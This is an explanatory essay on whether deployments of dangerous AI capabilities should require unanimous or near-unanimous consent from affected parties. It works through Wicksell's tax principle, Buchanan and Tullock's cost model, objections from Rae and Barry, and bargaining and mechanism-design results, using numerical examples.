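# Unanimity rules and veto rights for deploying high-risk AI capabilities

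## What it means to require everyone's consent to an AI release

A unanimity rule lets a group act only if every member agrees. Applied to AI, such a rule would keep a developer from deploying a dangerous system until everyone who bears part of the risk had accepted it. Deployment here means any step that makes a system or capability available for use, whether to the public, to chosen customers or to the developer's own staff. Economists have argued since the 1890s about whether a state may tax people for projects they do not want, and much, but not all, of that argument also applies to imposing risks on people.

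Suppose a developer is about to sell access to its newest model, which can find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. The developer and its investors would earn revenue. Customers could use the model to repair their own code, and many people who never buy access would benefit because their bank's software would become safer. The risk would spread further than the benefits, to patients of a hospital that is slow to install fixes and households served by a small water company with no security staff, many of them in countries where the developer has no office. Hardly any of these people have a say. The developer's executives decide, its board can overrule them, and a national government may be able to delay the release, which became a practical question in the United States in 2026.

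Anyone who bears part of the risk is an affected party, whether or not they use the system. If an attack on the hospital succeeds, its patients suffer an externality, which is a cost from a decision they could not prevent and cannot claim compensation for. The textbook example is factory smoke. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their book on how people choose constitutions, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) pointed out that a majority imposes costs on the minority it outvotes, just as a factory imposes them on its neighbours. The external cost of a voting rule is the loss a person expects from decisions taken without their consent, and in Buchanan and Tullock's account only unanimity reduces it to zero.

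A unanimous vote tests whether a change is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off, with each person judging their own case. Risk complicates this definition. A patient may reasonably accept a small chance of being harmed by an attack in return for safer software, and then be the one who is harmed. Because people consent to the risk rather than to its outcome, "better off" has to mean better off as judged at the time of the vote.

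There are three main ways to give affected parties some protection:

- Under a unanimity rule, the release goes ahead only if every member of a defined group agrees. Each member then has a veto right, the power to stop what all the others support.
- Under a supermajority rule, it goes ahead if at least *k* of the *n* members agree, where *k* is more than half of *n* but less than *n*. A threshold of 67 in a group of 100 allows the rest to overrule 33 people.
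- Under a compensation scheme, it goes ahead if the people whom it puts at risk receive payment, before or after any harm.

Buchanan and Tullock argued that requiring unanimity is the same test as requiring compensation, provided that "compensation" means whatever payment it takes to get a person's agreement. If the chimney's neighbours can name their price and somebody pays it, they vote yes. The two tests differ when a court or an agency sets the sum, because a neighbour who would have refused it has to accept it.

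### Wicksell's argument about taxes

The case for unanimity goes back to the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell's 1896 essay "A New Principle of Just Taxation". The essay rests on the moral claim that making someone pay towards an activity that does nothing for them, or even works against them, looks like "a blatant injustice" (English translation, quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017, in *Quotation of the Day 2232*).

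Wicksell wanted taxation to be as fair as an ordinary purchase, in which nobody pays more than they think the thing is worth. He thought parliaments made this impossible by deciding spending and taxes separately. According to Thomas (2023), in *Knut Wicksell*, his remedy was for parliament to vote on each project together with the taxes that pay for it. If a project is worth more than it costs, there must be a way to split the bill that leaves everyone better off, and everyone can vote for that. If nobody could find one, Wicksell took that as "the sole possible" proof that the project was not worth the sacrifice.

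Suppose three voters value a harbour at 60, 50 and 10, and it costs 90. If they split the cost evenly, at 30 each, the harbour passes by two votes to one and the third voter loses 20. If they instead pay 45, 37 and 8, all three gain, by 15, 13 and 2. If the harbour costs 135, an even split of 45 each still wins by two votes to one, since the first two voters gain 15 and 5 while the third loses 35. But the harbour is worth only 120 to the three of them together, so building it would be wasteful, and a unanimity rule would block it because no division of the cost could win all three votes.

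The scheme is only partly voluntary. Filoso (2026) observes in *The Impossible Unanimity* that voters consent to a package, but the state collects the tax by force once it passes. This matters because people who can enjoy a harbour without paying for it have every reason to understate its value to them. Voting on the whole package removes the option of letting others pay, since a voter who refuses the tax also loses the harbour.

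Thomas notes that Wicksell, who did not mean the rule to restrain government, expected the state to take on more work under it. He thought much of the bitter opposition to useful public institutions would disappear once people were sure they would never pay a larger share than they or their representatives had accepted.

Wagner, in *Knut Wicksell and Contemporary Political Economy*, describes unanimity as Wicksell's principle and "approximate unanimity" as his working rule, which Wicksell illustrated with majorities of three-quarters and seven-eighths. In a chamber of 100, those majorities could overrule up to 25 and 12 members respectively. Filoso also lists five-eighths, which could overrule up to 37 and is hard to reconcile with approximate unanimity.

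He stopped short of requiring full unanimity because a veto can be abused. The political injustices that worried him included obstruction by a minority with veto power, the influence of the rich, and the tyranny of accidental majorities. When a single party can block what almost everybody wants, it can use that power for blackmail. Economists call a party a holdout if it would gain from the plan as it stands but withholds consent to extract a larger payment. A holdout loses most of its leverage once the others can proceed without any one vote.

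Wagner compares the choice of a voting rule to the two errors of a statistical test. Full unanimity never approves a project that taxpayers think worthless, but some good projects are lost in the bargaining. Each reduction in the share of votes required allows some of those good projects to pass, along with some bad ones. Buchanan and Tullock later included this trade-off in a model for choosing a voting rule.

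### Buchanan's Wicksell and Musgrave's

Wicksell held that consent is fair only if what people start with is fair, a condition his readers have disputed ever since. If one voter owns most of the land and another owns nothing, a deal that both accept may still be, in his phrase, "a just part of an unjust whole". He therefore wanted heavy inheritance taxes, but the rich would veto those under a unanimity rule. Something other than the rule must therefore establish the fair starting point, and as Filoso reads him, Wicksell never explained what.

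Wicksell's two most influential readers each kept half of his problem. Richard Musgrave, who could read the essay in German, focused on fair distribution. He put redistribution in a separate, compulsory branch of the budget and left Wicksell's consent principle to govern the supply of public services. James Buchanan, who translated the essay into English, kept the consent requirement but applied it to the rules for making decisions. In his version, people agree unanimously on those rules, then make ordinary decisions with fewer votes. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Buchanan presented this as a voluntary exchange between two people, extended into a social contract in which nobody loses. Johnson (2006), in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, reports that scholars generally regard the two men's views of Wicksell as "radically different".

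Scholars disagree partly about whom the veto was meant to serve. Buchanan used it to restrain a state that majorities would otherwise keep expanding. Huhnholz (2021), in *Der permanente Fiskalvertrag*, finds that Wicksell's original proposal had nearly the opposite purpose. Sweden's parliament then tied the vote to property, which shut out a growing class of heavily taxed wage workers, and Wicksell wanted to give those workers control over what they paid. Blankart (1998), in *Was Knut Wicksell a conservative or a radical?*, agrees. He argues that Wicksell proposed votes for all and proportional representation, with unanimity as an added constraint, and that this would have shifted taxes from the poor to the rich.

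Huhnholz and Blankart have the stronger historical case. Their reading is also a warning to anyone who borrows the rule, because the voting threshold is easier to copy than the conditions around it. Filoso notes that sixteen American states now require a supermajority to raise taxes, including two-thirds in California and three-quarters in Arkansas. Those rules apply only to revenue, and they don't require a fair starting point or the joint vote on spending and taxes that made Wicksell's test work.

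### From taxes to risk

Wicksell's argument about taxes, adapted to risk, is that nobody should have to bear a danger from a release that does nothing for them. The developer should therefore offer the affected parties a package consisting of the release, its safeguards, and the compensation it will pay if things go wrong, and should go ahead only if nearly all of them accept. If the release is worth more than the risk, some acceptable package ought to exist.

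Failure to agree on an AI release doesn't prove that the release is a bad bargain, as it would for the harbour, because voters may disagree about the facts. A tax bill is a known sum, so a voter who refuses it reveals something about what the harbour is worth to them. A voter who refuses an AI release may value it as much as its supporters do but think an attack is ten times more likely. Risk is also harder to share out than a tax. A treasury can charge one voter 8 and another 45, but a developer can't move danger from the hospital's patients to its own shareholders, except by paying the patients or building a safer product.

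Wicksell could also assume one country, one parliament and one kind of decision. Anyone designing a consent rule for AI has to specify the countries, the decision-making body and the kinds of decision involved.

Unanimity protects only the people on the list of members, so the first step is to decide who belongs on it. In a Sweden where only property owners could vote, a unanimity rule would have protected only property owners. If the list holds the citizens of the developer's own country, customers of a foreign water company have no say. If it holds states, about two hundred governments represent eight billion people, and the smallest island state has the same veto as India. Each government's "yes" also binds the citizens who would have said "no". Future people are the hardest case because they cannot agree to anything. Counting them as full members would make unanimity impossible, but leaving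 them out ignores everyone who will live with a lasting harm. A trustee could vote on their behalf, but the consent would be the trustee's rather than theirs.

Nobody can poll eight billion people on every release, so representatives would have to consent on their behalf. Wicksell relied on representatives too. According to Wagner, he assumed that proportional representation could make parliament a fair miniature of the population, so that agreement in parliament would stand for agreement among the public. Huhnholz adds that a representative who blocks a project has to justify the refusal in a way that a private voter does not. But in a parliament of 300 seats, a group that makes up less than one voter in 300 may have nobody to object for it. The people whom a release endangers most could easily be a group of that size, scattered across many places.

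The rule must also name the act that needs consent. It could be the training of a model, its use inside the company, access for chosen customers, access for everyone, or publication of the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. A company can withdraw access but cannot recall published weights, so consent to publication has to come first. Following Buchanan, people could instead consent once to a set of rules under which individual releases need less than unanimous consent. Buchanan and Tullock's argument for this assumes that people choosing the rules do not know which side of later decisions they will be on. But a leading AI developer knows that it will be asking for permission, and a country with no AI industry knows that it will mostly be bearing risk. Agreeing on the rules may therefore be little easier than agreeing on a release.

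### The default outcome

The remaining choice is what happens by default if no agreement is reached. For Wicksell, the default was clearly no project and no tax. For AI, it could be either "no release" or "release allowed", so "unanimity" can describe two opposite policies.

In a council of ten states, unanimity to release means that the developer must withhold a model until all ten agree to its release. Unanimity to restrict means that the developer may release the model unless all ten agree to stop it. If nine states want to wait and one wants the release, the developer must withhold the model under the first rule but may release it under the second. The table adds rules that require a supermajority of seven to release or to restrict.

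| States in favour of release | All 10 needed to release | 7 needed to release | 7 needed to restrict | All 10 needed to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| 7 to 9 | No release | Release | Release | Release |
| 4 to 6 | No release | No release | Release | Release |
| 1 to 3 | No release | No release | No release | Release |
| 0 | No release | No release | No release | No release |

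The two unanimity rules give the same answer only when the states all agree. When they disagree, the default determines the outcome. This is a new form of Wicksell's worry about starting points, because the default determines who holds the right at the outset. If the default is "no release", the developer has to win over the people it would endanger, whereas if it is "release allowed", those people have to win over the developer's side, perhaps by paying it.

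A lower threshold makes the default matter less. With *n* members and a threshold of *k*, the two defaults give different results for 2*k* − *n* − 1 of the possible vote counts. With ten states, they differ for nine counts under unanimity, three at a threshold of seven, and only the five–five tie at a bare majority of six.

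## The cost of deciding against the cost of being overruled

Raising the voting threshold reduces the number of people who can be overruled but makes it harder to reach a decision. Buchanan and Tullock modeled this trade-off in "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", chapter 6 of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

Someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which later votes they will win expects two costs, both of which depend on *k*, the number of the *n* members who must agree. The external cost C(*k*) comes from decisions that pass against that person's wishes. It falls as *k* rises, because fewer such decisions can pass, and reaches zero when *k* = *n*. The decision cost D(*k*) is the time, effort and bargaining needed to get *k* members to agree, and it rises with *k*. The best rule is the *k* that minimizes C(*k*) + D(*k*).

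When *k* = 1, any member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a town where any resident can order road repairs and the property tax pays for them. Each resident gets a smoother street for a small share of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. An AI council that let any one government authorise a release would have the same fault, because that government's country would earn most of the revenue while every country shared the danger.

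Bargaining gets harder near unanimity because members become irreplaceable. If a deal needs six votes out of ten and one member asks for too much, the others can seek a vote from someone outside the deal, but they can't if it needs all ten. In chapter 8, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock describe towns where 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block a zoning change. A stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse a reasonable offer, because too few neighbours may join the protest. If the change needed every owner's consent, that owner could try to claim the whole profit from it. Decision costs therefore rise steeply when a rule requires the last few members' consent.

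### Why leave unanimity at all?

Buchanan and Tullock argued in *The Rule of Unanimity* that the only sound reason to accept less than unanimity is that agreement takes so much time and effort to reach. They rejected the common defense of majority rule, that it produces good decisions.

If bargaining took no time or effort, every project worth more than its cost could win unanimous approval, as Wicksell's harbour did at a price of 90. Lowering the threshold below unanimity would then let some bad projects through without adding any good ones.

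Buchanan and Tullock give the example of an oil field where many owners drill into the same pool. Each owner's drilling imposes costs on the rest, so they have reason to want a common limit. An owner with unusually modern equipment may well support a limit, but if a simple majority sets the quotas, it may choose quotas that suit the older rigs. The owner with modern equipment may still be better off than with no limit, but the majority has imposed an external cost on that owner that only a veto could have prevented.

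Because bargaining takes time and effort, a sensible person accepts a threshold lower than unanimity, even though some decisions will then do more harm than good. Buchanan and Tullock regarded majority rule as one of many "practical expedients" and complained that political theorists had mistaken it for the ideal.

### Ten blocs vote on AI releases

An invented example shows how the model would apply to AI. Ten blocs of countries vote on whether developers may release dangerous models, and the default is "no release". Let *E* be the loss that a typical bloc would expect if releases needed nobody's consent, and suppose that

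C(*k*) = *E*(1 − *k*/10)² and D(*k*) = 0.5*k*²

with both costs in the same unit of money. The table gives the results for two values of *E*.

| Blocs that must agree | Decision cost | External cost if *E* = 100 | Total | External cost if *E* = 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 250 | 262.5 |
| 6 | 18.0 | 16 | 34.0 | 160 | 178.0 |
| 7 | 24.5 | 9 | **33.5** | 90 | 114.5 |
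| 8 | 32.0 | 4 | 36.0 | 40 | 72.0 |
| 9 | 40.5 | 1 | 41.5 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | **50.0** |

At the lower stakes, the best rule is seven of ten, with a total cost of 33.5. When the stakes are ten times as high, unanimity is best, with a total cost of 50.0 compared with 50.5 for nine of ten. A bare majority of six would then cost 178, more than three times as much as unanimity.

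Unanimity wins by only half a unit, so a small change in costs could reverse the result. If one bloc holds out for a better deal and raises the cost of full agreement from 50 to 150, the best rule goes back to nine of ten. The stakes would then have to exceed 10,950 for unanimity to be the best rule again. Catastrophic stakes therefore favour unanimity only when they outweigh the cost of getting the last consent. In this example, the group loses very little by giving up the last veto, which supports Wicksell's preference for approximate unanimity.

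But the external cost of 10 under the nine-of-ten rule is an average, and it only reassures a bloc that expects to lose no more often than the others. If the same poor bloc loses every time, it bears the whole cost. Buchanan and Tullock conceded that their analysis has little relevance to a society with permanent and predictable coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage when people choose the rules. Countries that build frontier AI and countries that don't may well form such coalitions.

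### The answer depends on the curves

Other, equally plausible formulas give different answers. In the example, the external cost falls quickly at first and then levels off, so requiring an eighth consent reduces it only slightly. If it instead falls in a straight line, from 100 when nobody's consent is needed to zero when all ten must agree, and the decision costs stay the same, the best rule moves from seven of ten to unanimity. The total cost is then 54.5 under seven of ten and 50.0 under unanimity. This change of shape has the same effect on the best rule as raising the stakes tenfold.

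Buchanan and Tullock expected the cost of being overruled to follow a different pattern for the gravest decisions, those that could take away a person's property or basic rights. That cost stays high at almost every voting threshold and drops only when nearly everyone must agree. Someone facing it might prefer no collective decision at all to a rule that requires only seven in ten to agree.

The curve that fits AI depends on who bears the danger. If a release would endanger all ten blocs equally, any seven that approve it also risk their own citizens, so their caution helps protect the other three. If the danger falls mainly on two blocs with old software and weak hospitals, the other eight can approve the release at little risk to themselves. Requiring the agreement of at least one endangered bloc would then take a threshold of nine. Shared risks therefore call for a lower threshold than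 risks that fall on a few blocs.

The standard diagram assumes that each extra consent prevents less harm than the one before and is harder to obtain. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen, 2024) shows that both assumptions can fail. For instance, persuasion may get easier as support grows, because a hesitant voter is more willing to join a large majority than a small one.

If both curves bend the other way, the best rule is always at one of the two extremes, so we only need to compare the cost of letting everyone act freely with the cost of winning everyone's consent. If those costs are 100 and 50, unanimity is best. But if a holdout raises the cost of consent to 150, it is best to have no collective decision, which for AI means the developer decides alone. In the ten-bloc example, the same rise only moved the best rule from requiring ten blocs to requiring nine.

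Several rules may also tie for best. Nguyen gives a case where winning over each further voter costs as much as the harm it prevents. The total cost is then the same at every threshold, and people have to choose a threshold on other grounds, such as fairness, or bargain again over the rule.

Economists also disagree about whether a bare majority is special. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about it, because they had no reason to think that either curve in the diagram bends sharply at the halfway mark. But Dennis Mueller, as Nguyen notes, drew a kink in the decision-cost curve at that point. One argument for the kink is that if less than half the votes were enough to pass a measure, one group could pass it and another could pass its opposite.

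Nguyen's real-world example of unanimity is voting inside Communist parties, where proposals passed almost without dissent because members who opposed them risked their careers. Votes like these don't show that everyone gained. Similarly, a small state that approved an AI release for fear of losing aid would not have consented in Wicksell's sense.

### Adding the two costs together

The model weights external costs and decision costs equally. In *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, Brennan (2012) doubts that they are equally bad. People take on decision costs voluntarily when they bargain, but others force external costs on them. If coercion is bad in itself, external costs should count for more, and the best rule moves closer to unanimity. In the ten-bloc example with *E* = 100, doubling the weight on external costs raises the best threshold from seven to eight. Unanimity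 becomes the best rule only if external costs count more than nine and a half times as much as decision costs.

Brennan also gives an economist's likely answer, which is that any dislike people have of coercion is already part of the costs they expect.

A better answer, I would suggest to any defender of simple addition, lies in what Buchanan and Tullock include among decision costs.

The cost of deciding includes the losses from agreements that people never manage to reach, and nobody chooses to bear those losses. If ten blocs spend a year haggling over a model that could have repaired a hospital's software, the patients have no more choice about the delay than they would about an attack.

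### The cost of doing nothing

The best-known objection to unanimity is based on losses of this kind. Brian Barry raised it in *Political Argument* (1965), and Rae developed it in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975). A unanimity rule protects people from what the group does, but not from what private parties do while the group fails to act, or from losing benefits that only joint action could bring. Rae quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who wrote that government inaction is "as much a choice of policy" as action. If one member vetoes a plan and another objects to going without it, one of them has to live with an outcome they rejected. Rae concludes that a right of consent for everyone is logically impossible.

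Rae gives the example of a person with twenty-seven fur coats, who could keep the twenty-seventh even if giving it up would feed someone else's sick child. Rae also cites Alexander Hamilton's warning about a country that needs to make peace while its ally wants the war to continue. The harder it is for the government to reach a decision, the more easily the ally can block peace with bribes. Because the war continues unless the government decides to end it, a veto prolongs the war.

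Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, distinguish two complaints about supermajority rules. The first is that such rules treat the options unequally. If three of five voters want a change, a two-thirds rule keeps the status quo. If all five then switch sides, the rule still keeps the status quo, although a neutral rule would reverse the result. The second is that such rules treat people unequally, because those who prefer the status quo need fewer votes to get their way.

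Buchanan and Tullock had already replied to this in their book by distinguishing the power to impose a cost on other people from the power to stop others from imposing one. Suppose 100 people on a hayride come to a fork in the road, where 74 want to go right and 26 want to go left. If either choice needs 75 votes, neither group gets its way and everyone is stuck at the fork. Buchanan and Tullock therefore denied that the minority rules. If blocking counted as ruling, they pointed out, a unanimity rule would be the same as letting any one person decide for everybody. They also believed that a change worth making could always win unanimous support, given enough time to work out a compromise.

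Tullock replied to Rae in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (1975), and in the notes he defended markets as a default. He thought most market transactions do only trivial harm to outsiders, and that when this is true, the result is close to one in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. He added that most redistribution in modern welfare states moves money within the middle class, and fairly little from the rich to the poor. If he was right, abandoning unanimity might not feed the sick child either.

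Buchanan and Tullock include missed bargains in decision costs and compare each voting rule with the cost of leaving the matter to private choice, so the charge that their model ignores inaction goes too far. But their reply to the objection works only if the default is harmless. Nobody is hurt when a hayride stops at a fork, but if a factory is already polluting the air and any limit needs everyone's consent, the owner can veto the limit and smoke will keep entering the neighbours' homes. *The Rule of Unanimity* would solve this by taxing the neighbours to compensate the owner for installing smoke-control equipment. Everyone could agree to that, but the victims would be paying the person who harms them.

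For AI, the objection defeats a rule that lets developers release models unless all ten blocs agree to stop them, because a developer's home bloc could keep everyone else in danger by refusing. If the default is "no release", a veto leaves the affected parties roughly where they were, and Buchanan and Tullock's distinction mostly holds. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) argues that universal veto power makes sense only under this kind of default, where nothing may happen until everyone is willing not to veto it.

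Munger and Vanberg defend Buchanan by arguing that critics who reject the special position of the status quo need another way to judge whether it, or a change to it, is legitimate. Buchanan doubted that any such standard could exist apart from agreement.

### Delay and irreversible harm

A default of "no release" also harms people, such as the patients of a hospital that the withheld model could have protected. The decision cost should include their losses, which can change which rule is best.

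The decision cost in the ten-bloc example can be written as *bk*², where *b* was 0.5 before. The best threshold is the whole number nearest to 10*E*/(*E* + 100*b*), so it depends only on the ratio of *E* to *b*. If a new model multiplies both the potential harm and the cost of delay by ten, the best rule is still seven of ten. Higher stakes therefore justify unanimity only if the potential harm grows faster than the cost of delay.

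Irreversible harm is a reason to think that the cost of being overruled will often exceed the cost of deciding. Blocs that refuse a release in March and approve it in September lose six months of benefits, but they can't undo a decision to let a developer publish a model's weights.

Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 10 a month but has a one-in-ten chance of causing permanent damage of 1,000. If six months of further testing would remove the danger, waiting gives up benefits of 60 to avoid expected damage of 100. If the testing would take a year, waiting gives up 120 and is no longer worthwhile.

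This calculation favours a pause with an end date over an open-ended veto, which could lose the benefits for good. But it does not account for irreversible losses from delay, such as the death of a patient before a treatment arrives. It also omits rival developers outside the agreement. A six-month pause provides little protection if one of them is going to release an equally dangerous model in two months.

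The size and variety of the group also affect the decision cost. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock recommend making each decision in the smallest group that includes everyone it seriously affects, because a simple majority requires persuading 51 people in a group of 100 but 501 in a group of 1,000. If misuse of a model could harm people in any country, that group may have to include the whole world.

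Buchanan and Tullock also found that people who share few values want a threshold close to unanimity, because they have more to fear from one another's decisions, but their differences make agreement at that threshold especially hard to reach. They advised such groups to leave more matters to private choice, which for dangerous AI would return the decision to the developer.

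## Why bargaining for universal consent fails in large groups

Buchanan and Tullock counted the difficulty of reaching agreement mainly as time and effort. If those were the only obstacles, quicker and easier negotiation would make universal consent achievable. The economist Ronald Coase made the best-known argument for this view in his 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost", reprinted in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* (Coase 1988). He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would always rearrange their legal rights when this raised the total value of what they produce. The law professor Pierre Schlag points out that George Stigler, not Coase, first stated this as the "Coase theorem", in 1966.

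Suppose a release would earn a developer 100 and cost one hospital 60. If the hospital has the right to stop the release, the developer can pay it between 60 and 100 to consent, and both gain. If the developer has the right to go ahead, the hospital would pay at most 60 to prevent the release, which is too little, so the release happens. If the hospital would lose 150 instead, the release doesn't happen, whoever holds the right. Who holds the right affects who pays whom, but it doesn't change what gets released.

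Coase thought that in the real world, the costs of bargaining prevent many worthwhile deals. People have to find each other, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation was most likely to help in cases like smoke, which affects so many people that private deals cost too much, and a dangerous AI release could affect more people than the smoke from any one chimney.

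### One refusal in a hundred

Suppose each member of a group independently has a 1% chance of refusing a release. The chance that all *n* members agree is then 0.99 to the power *n*.

| Group size | Chance that everyone agrees | Chance that at least 98% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | over 99% |

For a group of 1,000 to reach full agreement nine times out of ten, each member could refuse only about once in 10,000 votes. By contrast, a rule that tolerates refusals from up to 2% of members works better as the group grows.

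These figures depend heavily on people deciding independently. If people refused only for a shared reason, such as an alarming safety test, 1,000 people might agree nearly as often as ten. But some people will refuse by mistake, on principle, or because they want money.

Holdouts can block a release that would benefit every party. Suppose ten parties, each with a veto, would share a total gain of 700 from a release. An equal split would give each party 70, but each may demand 100 because it can threaten to block the release and destroy the whole gain. The demands then total 1,000, and the deal collapses. Parties that sign early give up their leverage, so each has a reason to sign last. This can happen even when every party knows exactly what the others stand to gain.

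### What consent costs when losses are private

Bargaining gets harder when people's stakes are known only to themselves. Suppose that 90% of people would gain 1 from a release and 10% would lose 2. In a group of 1,000, the gains total 900 and the losses 200, a net gain of 700 before counting the developer's profit. If the developer could identify the losers, it would pay them 2 each, at an average cost of 0.2 per member of the group.

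If there is no way to tell who would lose from a release, everybody can claim to be a loser. Let *p* be the probability that the capability is released if a given person reports a loss, and *q* the probability that it is released if that person reports a gain.

- A true loser agrees only if the average payment is at least 2*p*.
- A gainer who pretends to be a loser collects that payment and also enjoys the release, which is worth 3*p* in total.
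- An honest gainer already gets *q* from the release itself, so the developer has to pay 3*p* − *q* to keep that person honest.

The average payment per head is therefore 0.1 × 2*p* + 0.9 × (3*p* − *q*), or 2.9*p* − 0.9*q*. In a large group, one person's report hardly affects whether the release happens, so *p* and *q* are almost equal. If the release is nearly certain, the average payment is about 2 per head, ten times the true losses.

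Small groups cost the developer less because one member's lie could block the release. Suppose a mediator approves the release whenever the group's gains at least match its losses, which here means whenever at least two-thirds of members report a gain. The developer must then pay an average of 1.46 per member in a group of three, 1.85 in a group of ten, and effectively 2 in a group of a hundred.

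A developer that earns 1.5 per head can't afford this, although the release would be worth 2.2 per head to everyone together. It could instead pay nobody and go ahead only if no one objects. But then the chance of release is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 35% for ten people and 0.003% for a hundred.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that under mild conditions no way of bargaining can solve this problem in large groups. They considered a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows what a "yes" is worth to them and these values are independent. As the group grows, the probability that it reaches an efficient "yes" goes to zero. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is the efficient answer.

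The proof covers every kind of negotiation because of the revelation principle. A mediator could reach any outcome that people would reach by haggling if it asked them for their valuations under rules that give nobody a reason to lie. The proof therefore only has to show that no such mediator can succeed.

Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, had reached a similar result for a factory that must compensate its neighbours before it may pollute. The neighbours exaggerate their suffering, and in a large town the factory can't pay them all and still make a profit.

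A more recent paper, *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026), drops the assumption that the scheme's designer knows how common each type of person is. It studies a profit-seeking firm that guards against the worst cases when deciding whether to produce a public good, meaning one that everybody can enjoy at once. With many people and a constant cost per person, the firm is likely to produce the good only when nearly everyone values it highly.

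In the example, a developer that earned more than 2 per affected person could pay everyone. This is plausible for a factory with fifty neighbours. But a developer with a $20 billion profit that needed the consent of eight billion people could offer them at most $2.50 each.

A government could cover the shortfall. Even trade between buyers and sellers is known to need an outside subsidy if it is to be efficient, honest and voluntary, and *The Fiscal Limits of Efficient Trade* (Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla, 2026) looks for ways to limit that subsidy. For one buyer and one seller whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its scheme cuts the worst-case subsidy from 1 to 1/4. But when a release endangers a whole country, the affected parties are also the taxpayers, so they would fund their own compensation through a tax that nobody had asked them to approve.

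### Cheaper bargaining does not help

Several writers expect AI to revive Coase's idea. *The Coasean Singularity?* argues that AI agents acting for people will greatly reduce the cost of finding, negotiating and completing deals. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, imagines such agents faithfully representing people in negotiations.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, proposes a way to deal with holdouts. Homeowners facing a developer would join a bargaining club. Each would enter the lowest sum they would accept into software that turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for everyone. Krier argues that people would have no reason to inflate their figure, because this wouldn't raise their own payment and might make the deal fail.

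In the AI example, the club would owe the same total as before. The common price has to satisfy people who lose 2, so everyone gets 2, including the 90% who gain. A lower price would leave the losers worse off, so they would no longer consent. Krier would also charge people a regular fee based on the price they name. This discourages exaggeration, but it would also charge the hospital's patients for truthfully reporting a large loss.

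AI agents make it easier for people to talk, but they don't remove people's reasons for lying. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar point about bargaining between the agents themselves. It predicts that as agents become more capable, the main limit on what they tell each other will be their incentive to keep information private.

Another obstacle to deals among developers is that each may gain by breaking them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for one another's products. Every firm would do better if all held back, but each does better still by automating while the others hold back. Free negotiation doesn't change this incentive, and no agreement lasts unless something binds the firms to it.

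Krier concedes that bargaining cannot address some dangers. Nobody can make a deal with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and Krier leaves catastrophic risks of this kind to the state.

### Dividing the right between developer and public

When people have private information, the default outcome affects what gets released, although the Coase theorem says it shouldn't. *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman, 1999) compares two defaults for a town and a polluting factory. If the residents can forbid pollution, they overstate the harm to get more money, as Rob found. If the factory may pollute freely, the residents have to pay it to stop, and each understates the harm in the hope that others will pay. In a large town, the residents fail to raise the money.

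Neeman proposes splitting the right. The factory may produce up to some level without asking anyone, and any resident can stop it from going higher. Residents might then end up selling permission for more pollution or paying for less. Exaggerating the harm would raise what they receive in the first case and what they pay in the second, so they have less reason to lie. Neeman shows that for some towns a range of levels makes voluntary bargaining fully efficient, so lawmakers needn't find an exact one. For others, an arbitrator has to force the bargain on people, but little force is needed if the level is well chosen.

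A comparable rule for AI would let a developer serve a limited number of vetted customers without asking for consent, but require consent for general access. This is the most promising of the theoretical remedies when a release can be limited by degree, as with access to a hosted model. It doesn't work for publishing a model's weights, because publication can't be partial in this way. Neeman also assumes that whoever sets the limit knows roughly how harms and profits are distributed, which may be unknown for a new capability.

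Another remedy is to have people decide whether to take part before they learn their own stakes. Le and colleagues show that this sometimes lets efficient schemes avoid any deficit, and their method extends to public goods. In the example, someone who doesn't yet know whether they will gain 1 or lose 2 expects to gain 0.7, and would agree without payment. This supports Buchanan's idea of consenting to rules in advance, but only for capabilities whose victims nobody can predict.

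### When one person's loss is a clue to another's

Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem assumes that one person's loss gives no information about another's. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, thought this unrealistic for many kinds of pollution. When scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons were thinning the ozone layer, many people probably changed their minds about the factories at the same time. A mediator who has heard from everyone else can then make a good guess about the remaining person's loss and use that guess to discourage lying.

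Pesendorfer's scheme pays people who report a loss only if everyone reports one. Suppose there are 1,000 people, every possible share of losers is equally likely, and the release will go ahead if they accept the scheme. A loser's own loss suggests that losses are common, so a loser puts the chance that all the others are losers too at 2 in 1,001, while a gainer puts it at about 2 in a million. If the scheme promises each person 1,001 when everyone reports a loss, that promise is worth 2 to a loser, which is just enough to win consent, and 0.002 to a gainer, who has almost no reason to lie. Pesendorfer proved that a scheme of this kind lets a large group approve a project whenever it is efficient, even though everyone keeps a veto.

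It is hard to imagine anyone using this for AI. The losers get nothing if 999 people lose and one gains, but if all 1,000 lose, the mediator owes them about a million for harm worth 2,000. Pesendorfer's version at least never requires people to pay in, whereas older schemes of this type also require huge payments from some people. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) describes mechanisms based on such bets as fragile, but agrees that people's values for public goods are probably correlated.

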